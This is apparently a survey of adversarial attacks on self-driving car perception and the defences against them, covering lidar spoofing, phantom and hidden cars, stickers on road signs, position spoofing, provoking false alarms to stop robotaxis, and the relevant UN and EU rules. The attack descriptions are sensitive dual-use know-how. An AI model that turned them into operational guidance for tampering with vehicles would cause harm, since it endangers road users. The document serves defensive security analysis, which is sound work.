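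Details of the driving software can also stop an attack. Apollo smooths an object's recorded path before predicting where it will go, and may skip the prediction if the object is moving too slowly. Researchers have fooled the neural predictor, but Apollo uses it only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. An attack that works on a simple chain of research models may therefore fail on Apollo.

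But the later steps can also enlarge a small error. Using recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history, and the software stopped predicting its path. The car stayed in the sensor data throughout, so this attack needs less precision than hiding the car. However, the team changed the labels directly in software and did not show that a roadside attacker could do the same.

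### Simulated attacks on Waymo data

Large tests of recent lidar models are still mostly done in simulation. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) altered lidar data from 195 real drives in Waymo's public collection, each about 20 seconds long. To create phantom cars, they copied the lidar points of real cars into new scenes, 15 to 20 metres ahead, and deleted any points the laser could not have reached because something blocked it. To hide real cars, they deleted 90 to 100% of the points in a sector between 10 and 60 degrees wide. Each attack lasted 3.2 seconds.

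The team tested nine perception models, four of which appear below. Accuracy is each model's mean average precision when not under attack. The phantom is a parked car, made of 500 to 1,000 points, that the vehicle approaches.

| Model | Input | Accuracy | Phantom accepted | Car hidden, 20° sector | Car hidden, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One lidar frame | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
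| LoGoNet | Camera and lidar | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| MSF-8f | Eight lidar frames | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 lidar frames | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The more accurate models were better at finding hidden cars but accepted more phantoms. The wider sector hid fewer cars because the simulated attack left 10% of the points in it, whereas the 20-degree attack left none. A car that normally returns 1,000 points would keep about 100, and a good model can often recognise it from those.

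Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method makes models detect phantoms as real objects. Developers copy cars from one lidar scene into another to give the model more examples, sometimes in places where the laser could not have seen them. A phantom then looks much like the training data. The evidence is indirect, and retraining the same models without copied cars would test the idea more directly.

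They also added a learned memory to another model to compare each frame with a prediction of its contents. The memory reduced the success rate of the 60-degree removal attack from 87% to 82%, but raised the success rate of a parked phantom with 300 to 500 points from 24% to 30%. A learned defence against missing objects can therefore make attacks that add false objects more likely to succeed.

Average precision, the usual accuracy score, barely reflected these failures. MSF-8f's score fell only from 74.4 to 74.1 during the attack in which it accepted 54% of the phantoms, because one false car has little effect on an average over thousands of real ones. A manufacturer that judged a defence by this score could miss a serious weakness.

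The camera did little to protect LoGoNet, although Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) had found that the lidar attacks known at the time could not disrupt camera-lidar fusion. This may be because LoGoNet combines the two sensors' features inside one network instead of comparing a separate result from each. The scoring may also exaggerate the problem, because a hidden car counted as found only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. A roughly placed box counted as a miss even if it would still have made the vehicle brake.

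The simulation cannot be used to estimate crash rates, because it ends with the perception model and its removal scores include only frames in which the simulated attack fired. Zhang, Panse and colleagues add that the results still need to be confirmed with real spoofing equipment.

### Stickers on signs and commercial cars

Tests on commercial cars include software that researchers cannot inspect. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such results hold more generally by trying three published sticker attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks had already fooled recognition models other than the ones they were designed on.

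The team computed each attack using two public perception models and put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognises both signs, so the team tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. Every car displayed every unaltered sign it was tested on.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect in any of three runs. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, they worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models.

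Part of the explanation may be that cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work the whole time the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign only has to be detected once.

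If the car has m separate chances to memorise the sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, the overall success rates are

hiding a real sign: xᵐ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and showing a false sign succeeds 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to new outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks, made on research models whose structure the attacker knew. One attack succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate against a car with memory was 6.6%. The most successful attack's rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%.

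The formulas assume that a sticker's chances of working at different distances are independent, but a sticker that works at 20 metres will often work at 18 metres too, which would make hiding easier than calculated. The explanation also fits the cars' results poorly, because the only car without a memory resisted all the stickers and the car that was fooled had one. Differences between the cars' perception models probably mattered at least as much as memory.

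The experiment also favoured the cars by giving them a long time to detect the sign. They drove across a rooftop car park at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign, which gave them some 22 seconds. At 30 mph they would have had less than four. Three runs per combination are few, since an attack that fails three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. But 84 consecutive failures across the 28 combinations make it unlikely that these stickers are a general danger to the tested cars.

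The team did not show false signs to the cars, so the results provide less evidence about them. For unfamiliar research models, the team estimated a success rate of 64.2% for one paper's false sign and 12.4% for the same paper's hiding attack. Most earlier work on stop signs concentrated on hiding them, so it may have studied the harder attack.

### Lidar attacks on moving vehicles

Until recently, researchers had demonstrated lidar spoofing on vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h, from at most 15 metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes roadside equipment that finds a lidar by its infrared light and automatically keeps a laser aimed at it. The researchers used it to attack a vehicle driving at 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away.

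At 60 km/h, the attack hid an object at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance. A half-second delay in reacting would add another 8 metres to the stopping distance. Closing from 110 to 20 metres takes 5.4 seconds, longer than the three seconds for which a tracker typically retains a lost object. At the same speed, the equipment could also inject more than 1,000 false points, enough to create even the hardest phantoms in the ATLAS tests.

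Coded pulses did not prevent the attack. An adapted version that uses knowledge of when the lidar scans each direction removed at least 96% of the points in a 20-degree sector from all three commercial lidars tested. On the moving vehicle, it succeeded every time until the vehicle was 40 metres away, while the simpler attack on a lidar without such a code kept succeeding every time until the vehicle was somewhat closer. A vehicle at 60 km/h can normally stop in 40 metres, so the code may still have given the vehicle useful time to brake.

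In a separate test, the team attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving program. The vehicle did not detect an object the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock car. This is much stronger evidence than a perception model's score, because the error passed through the whole driving system. But according to the project's website, the hiding test ran at only 5 km/h, at night on a private road. The attack at 60 km/h and the crash were separate experiments, and neither shows what a vehicle with several lidars, radars and cameras would do.

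The same kind of equipment can also corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) spoofed the lidar of real ground vehicles and shifted the position computed by three popular localisation programs by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane. An error that large could steer a vehicle into oncoming traffic, although a check against satellite or inertial data might detect the jump.

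*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a much simpler attack, which researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. The attacker sticks a particular kind of tape over a lidar or a camera. This requires access to the parked vehicle, but the tape then stays in place without aiming, so an effective attack would easily meet the survey's continuity condition. Laskov's short account includes no success rates, so the sticker and laser tests are much stronger evidence. Someone inspecting the sensors before a trip could find the tape, so the attack suits a private car better than a robotaxi that staff clean every day.

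### Attacks outside research

None of these experiments measures how often people attack vehicle sensors on public roads. A 96% success rate applies only after someone has chosen a site, built the equipment and aimed it at a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues surveyed research publications, not accident or police records, so they counted attacks that researchers have tried.

Accident records might not show whether a sensor was attacked. A sticker may still be on the road sign when the police arrive, but an infrared laser leaves no physical trace. If the vehicle stored only its final list of detected objects, investigators might be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary perception error. This is a practical reason to keep raw sensor data from just before a collision or an emergency stop.

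### When a modest defence is enough

Even an imperfect defence can stop an attack that has to succeed many times in a row. Suppose a sticker has to hide a sign five times, with an independent 90% chance each time. It succeeds every time in 59% of cases. A defence that lowers the 90% chance to 70% cuts this to 17%. The defence would therefore prevent most of the successful attacks on the road, even though it would look mediocre on a benchmark for perception models.

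This supports the proponents of AI in every sensor, because their detectors don't have to catch every altered frame if the tracker can keep following an object between attacked frames. Critics who cite a detector's failures on single images may underestimate its value in a vehicle.

The same defence would be almost useless against a false sign. If it lowered the attack's success rate at each of five chances from 90% to 70%, the car would still memorise the sign at least once 99.8% of the time. A hand-written rule that the car must detect the sign at at least three of the five chances before memorising it could help more. With a better defence that lowered the success rate at each chance to 30%, the rule would reduce the probability of memorising the false sign from 83% to 16%.

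That rule makes it easier to hide a real sign, because the attacker needs to suppress only three of the five detections, in any combination. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, the attacker would hide the sign half the time, compared with 3% under the original rule. A manufacturer might therefore require several detections for signs that raise the speed limit but only one for a stop sign, because falsely detecting a stop sign is usually less dangerous than missing one.

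### Where defences break the chain

Zhang and colleagues also place each kind of defence on their graph:

| Defence | Error it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and checks on raw signals | The false measurement | Protects one kind of sensor, and stronger attacks can defeat it |
| Sensor fusion | The combined estimate | Attacks designed to dominate fusion |
| More robust AI models | The model's output | Often no proof, and adaptive attacks |
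| Consistency checks | False or missing objects | Errors precise and lasting enough to look normal |
| Checks on the driving commands | The planned manoeuvre | Small or brief deviations |
| Cooperation between vehicles | Wrong positions and objects | Depends on communication and trust |

Only the third kind of defence has to use a learned model, although developers can use learned models in most of the others. The table also shows why several imperfect defences can work well together, since a later step may stop an error that one defence misses. But it does not rank the defences or estimate how many dangerous manoeuvres each would prevent.

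Researchers usually measure defences on single components, just as they do attacks. For example, in *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues report a 100% success rate for a defence against an attack on lidar object detection. That rate does not measure the share of collisions or emergency stops the defence would prevent. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, lists limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps.

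A new defence helps the vehicle only if it stops attacks that would otherwise succeed. Suppose the tracker and sensor fusion already stop 90 of 100 attacks, and a new detector catches 80 of the 100. If it also catches 80% of the ten attacks they miss, only two get through. If all 80 are among the 90 already stopped, ten still get through and the detector adds only false alarms. This overlap is plausible because crude attacks are the easiest both to detect and to filter out.

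To measure the difference, researchers would have to run the same adaptive attacks on a complete vehicle with and without the detector, and count dangerous manoeuvres instead of altered frames. They could do much of this in simulation and check the most important cases on a test track. Without such tests, a manufacturer cannot tell whether spending money on a learned detector would protect passengers better than spending it on a second radar.

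## Responding to an alarm, and what regulators and manufacturers require

A detector protects people only if the vehicle acts on its alarm. If the driving software ignores the alarm, the vehicle will still brake for a phantom car or drive into a hidden one. CARAMEL's traffic-sign device only warned the person on board, which is little use in a robotaxi whose passengers have no brake pedal. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) argues that detection has to come with diagnosis (finding out which sensor is giving false readings) and recovery (controlling the vehicle without relying on that sensor).

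### What a vehicle can do after an alarm

The vehicle can ignore the suspect sensor and drive using the others, provided that the alarm has identified the right sensor. CARAMEL's camera system always identified the camera as the faulty sensor, so an attacker who put a phantom object into the lidar data could make the vehicle discard accurate camera data and act on the false lidar data.

Even correctly discarding the compromised sensor makes the next attack easier, because a vehicle left with only two independent readings can no longer determine which one is false. An attacker could therefore provoke an alarm about one sensor and then falsify another.

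Slowing down gives the vehicle more time and shortens its braking distance, which is v²/2a for speed v and deceleration a. At 4 m/s², a vehicle needs 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 15 metres from 40 km/h. However, sudden slowing can surprise the driver behind, and a slower vehicle stays within reach of a roadside laser for longer.

The strongest response is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires one when a failure prevents a fully automated vehicle from driving. The vehicle should stop in the safest possible place and normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². This suits a vehicle that has lost a sensor on a clear road, but one travelling at 60 km/h towards a car 20 metres ahead would need emergency braking instead.

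The vehicle could also ignore an object that the detector has flagged as false. Let p be the probability that the object is real despite the alarm, H the harm of hitting a real object and B the harm of braking for a phantom. Ignoring the object causes less expected harm than braking only if

p · H < (1 − p) · B

If hitting a real car is 1,000 times as harmful as braking needlessly, deleting a detected car is justified only when the probability that it is real is below about 0.1%. But attacks are so rare that nearly all alarms from a detector that judges single frames would be false, so that probability would usually be close to 100%. Such an alarm can justify more caution but not deleting an object. Deleting one requires separate evidence, such as laser beams passing through the place where the car should be.

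### Provoking false alarms

Provoking an alarm is easier than evading a detector, because the attacker does not also have to fool the perception model. The anomaly score only has to exceed the threshold:

s(x + δ) > τ

If a vehicle stops at every alarm, an attacker may be able to stop it with interference too crude to create a convincing phantom object, because the interference only has to trigger the detector. Lowering the detection threshold to catch more attacks makes this easier.

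An attacker who keeps up the interference could prolong the stop, because the European Commission's 2022 text lets a vehicle leave its stopped state only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. The operator may request a move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed the vehicle would cover 50 metres in 30 seconds, perhaps enough to get away from a lamp or a sign, but it would have to rely on whatever sensors still worked.

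Repeated stops can also overload the operators. If one roadside pattern stops 60 robotaxis in an hour and each stop takes an operator five minutes to resolve, that creates 300 minutes of work, enough to occupy five operators for that hour.

A false signal might stop a vehicle even if it has no attack detector. The same regulation requires a vehicle to stop when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, which can include fog and poor light, so a signal that resembles thick fog might trigger a stop.

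A manufacturer can make stops harder to provoke by grading the vehicle's response to alarms. One weak alarm might only make the vehicle slow slightly and record its data, while a full stop requires either evidence from a second, unrelated check or the loss of a sensor the vehicle needs. An attacker can still stop the vehicle by blinding such a sensor, but the vehicle should stop in that case because driving on would be worse.

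### Driving on without the sensor

Recovery methods try to keep the vehicle under control during an attack. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes one, Software Sensor-based Recovery, which uses a model of the vehicle to calculate what its sensors should read. Its errors stay small if the attacker has falsified one sensor, but according to the paper, this method and another, PID-Piper, are ineffective when several sensors are under attack. The paper's own method, DeLorean, first identifies which sensors are compromised and then reconstructs their readings.

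*SpecGuard* (2024) argues that correcting the readings is not enough. It found that a vehicle's normal controller overcompensates during an attack, so the vehicle also needs a different way of steering and braking. SpecGuard learns one by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. This is a promising use of AI, because the controller must handle many combinations of speed, position and missing data. But the work was on robotic vehicles such as drones and small rovers, and a car in traffic has much less room for error.

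A slow attack can also corrupt the data before any alarm. DeLorean's designers calculate the longest time W that an attack can stay undetected and coordinate recovery with it. For example, a vehicle could go back to its estimated position W seconds before the alarm and calculate its path since then from inertial data. If the sideways acceleration has a constant error of 0.05 m/s², the position error after a further T seconds is

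e = 0.025 · (W + T)²

A vehicle at 60 km/h needs about four seconds to stop at 4 m/s². With T = 4, the error is 0.9 metres if W is 2 seconds, 2.0 metres if W is 5 and 4.9 metres if W is 10. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so without another sensor, even two seconds of undetected attack could carry it over the lane line. A faster detector makes recovery safer but usually raises more false alarms.

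### The cybersecurity rules

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets out the main international rules on vehicle cybersecurity in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). Before an authority approves a type of vehicle, the manufacturer has to assess the vehicle's risks, including how its parts interact, and introduce and test "proportionate" protection. The manufacturer also has to enable the vehicle to detect and prevent attacks, and provide data for analysing them. At least once a year, it has to report on new attacks and confirm that the protection still works.

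These requirements do not mention machine learning, so a learned detector can count as protection if the manufacturer shows that it works. But it cannot simply replace a fixed defence. An annex lists threats and measures against them, and manufacturers must use every listed measure relevant to a risk they have identified. If those measures are insufficient, they must add others.

Industry and regulators have disagreed about what this list should contain. At a UN meeting in January 2023, an expert from the engineering association SAE International said cryptographic authentication may be a good defence against false satellite signals, but he did not want the annex to include it as an example until production vehicles widely used it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Later that year, the countries voted 35 to 0 for better explanations and examples of spoofing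 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023).

It is less clear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a road sign. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker does not alter those components. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which probably includes stickers, but an authority could interpret this phrase more narrowly.

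The regulation also weakens premise 5, the claim that manufacturers can update a model quickly. Manufacturers have to notify the authority of every modification that affects the vehicle type's cybersecurity performance, and the authority may require further tests. A retrained attack detector would probably count as one. These checks are useful because retraining can introduce new false alarms or a backdoor, but they take time.

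In a footnote, the regulation names ISO/SAE 21434 as an example of what the authorities' staff should know. This engineering standard sets out processes for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life but does not prescribe particular defences.

### Rules for automated driving and AI

A separate UN regulation, No. 185, will cover automated driving itself. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the new rules as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Countries approved them in June 2026, but the regulation is not yet in force. The UN notified the parties to the underlying agreement on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object within six months. That many objections are unlikely, because the vote was unanimous and more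 than half of the parties took part. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

The new regulation relies more on safety management, monitoring on the road and a "safety case" than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. A manufacturer could include a learned defence in its safety case, but would have to persuade the authority that the defence works. Because earlier defences have been broken, the authority should ask for adaptive attacks by outsiders. If it accepts only the designers' own tests, the manufacturer could meet the rules with a defence that fails on the road.

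A parallel regulation under another agreement covers countries such as the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety agency, explains that each country must still decide how much of it to adopt into national law. China has published its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. The standard requires a minimum risk manoeuvre if a person who should take over does not.

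The EU's 2022 rules require protection from "unauthorised access" in accordance with Regulation 155. That wording again fits malware better than a laser or a sticker. The rules also require the vehicle to record when, where and why it carried out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The required record does not include raw sensor data, so it might show that the vehicle stopped because its sensors conflicted without showing what the lidar received. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* has since amended these rules.

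Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about attacks on learned models. It requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, and lists poisoned training data and adversarial examples among the threats. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to vehicles only indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take them into account when it writes vehicle rules on AI used as a safety component.

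Three other documents offer guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the American standards institute, classifies attacks and countermeasures and discusses the countermeasures' limitations. In 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre recommended systematic security checks of AI models and data in autonomous vehicles. Neither these documents nor Regulation 155 declares a learned defence sufficient, but the regulation would let a manufacturer rely heavily on one where its listed measures are insufficient and the tests are convincing.

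### What manufacturers say about their sensors

Waymo, Mobileye and Tesla have publicly described very different sensor designs. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar with overlapping fields of view, and presents the overlap as redundancy. Mobileye's "True Redundancy" design has one subsystem that models the surroundings from cameras alone and another that models them from radar and lidar. Tesla announced in 2021 that it would remove radar from some of its cars and rely on cameras and neural networks.

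Mobileye's separate subsystems should make it easier to notice when an attack has deceived only one of them, but how much this helps depends on what the vehicle does when they disagree. Tesla's choice to omit lidar gives attackers fewer targets, since they cannot inject false laser points, but it also removes independent measurements that could expose an attack on the cameras.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues use Tesla as their main example of the move towards vision-only driving. They consider defences against GPS spoofing and attacks on lidar and radar relatively mature, and warn that relying on vision creates new weaknesses throughout the vehicle. The lidar attacks at 60 km/h suggest that "mature" is too generous, but the warning about cameras fits the evidence on patches and misleading signs. It is impossible to tell from the companies' descriptions of their sensors which defences their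 software contains, and therefore which company is best protected.

### A layered defence against the phantom car

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score 30 defences on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and resource efficiency. No defence against the phantom car does well on all four, so a manufacturer would have to combine several. The design below is for a vehicle with lidar, radar and stereo cameras.

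| Layer | Learned or fixed | What it stops | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded, randomly timed laser pulses | Fixed | False echoes with the wrong timing | False points reach the perception model |
| Perception model that accounts for objects hiding one another | Learned | Sparse phantoms in plain view | The model reports a car |
| Free-space check | Fixed | Phantoms that laser beams pass through | The phantom remains in the lidar results |
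| Comparison with radar and stereo cameras | Fixed rule, partly learned inputs | Phantoms that only the lidar detects | The vehicle treats the phantom as real |
| Anomaly detector using all sensors | Learned | Possibly new attacks | A missed attack changes nothing, and a false alarm slows the vehicle slightly |
| Graded response | Fixed | Hard braking on weak evidence | The vehicle stops needlessly or, worse, ignores a real car |

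In the tests by Sun and colleagues, 5.5% of phantom car attacks succeeded against the free-space check and 2.3% against the redesigned perception model. If the two defences failed independently, about 0.13% of attacks would get past both. But both rely on the same physical fact, so they may fail together. In the worst case, the free-space check catches nothing that the redesigned model misses, and 2.3% still get through. Radar is more valuable here because injected laser light produces no radar echo.

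A vehicle can gain time to check an alarm by braking lightly at first. Suppose that it is travelling at 50 km/h and a car appears in the lidar data 30 metres ahead. A gentle stop at 4 m/s² takes 24 metres, which leaves 0.4 seconds, or about four lidar scans, to decide. If the vehicle instead brakes at 2 m/s² immediately, after one second it has slowed to 43 km/h and is 17 metres from the object. If the other sensors confirm a real car, braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road stops the vehicle with 7 metres to spare. If they show that it is a phantom, the vehicle has lost only 7 km/h. With an object 15 metres ahead, the vehicle has no time to check and has to brake hard at once, so a phantom that close would still succeed.

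The anomaly detector is the only layer intended for attacks that nobody has described, but it is also the easiest to trigger. It can therefore slow the vehicle and save the raw data for the manufacturer, but it cannot stop the vehicle or delete a detected object. An attacker gains little by triggering it, and the other layers still apply if an attack evades it.

The free-space check is easier to interpret than an anomaly score. It can record how many beams passed through the supposed car, and an engineer can verify that count afterwards and include it in a safety case. An anomaly score of 0.83 gives the engineer and the vehicle little indication of what is wrong.

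**Resources.** Coding the pulses needs little power but requires a suitable lidar. *SpecGuard* notes that manufacturers have not widely adopted signal filters that require redesigned hardware, so many vehicles would lack the first layer. The comparison uses sensors the vehicle already has for driving, but for a car with only cameras it would mean buying a radar.

A roadside mirror could still defeat the free-space check, and a stereo camera would place the reflected car behind the mirror, as the lidar does. A large metal mirror might redirect radar as well. The manufacturer would need a separate filter such as MirrorGuard, whose 0.73-second delay would use up most of the second gained by braking early.

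The most dangerous mistake would be ignoring a real car. The vehicle should therefore ignore an object only if lidar beams pass through it and neither the radar nor the cameras detect anything there. A lack of radar detection is weak evidence that a parked car isn't there, because radar software often filters out stationary objects so that the vehicle doesn't brake for bridges and signs. The vehicle then has to rely mostly on its cameras, and at night or in fog it may have to brake for an object that isn't there because it cannot rule out a real car.
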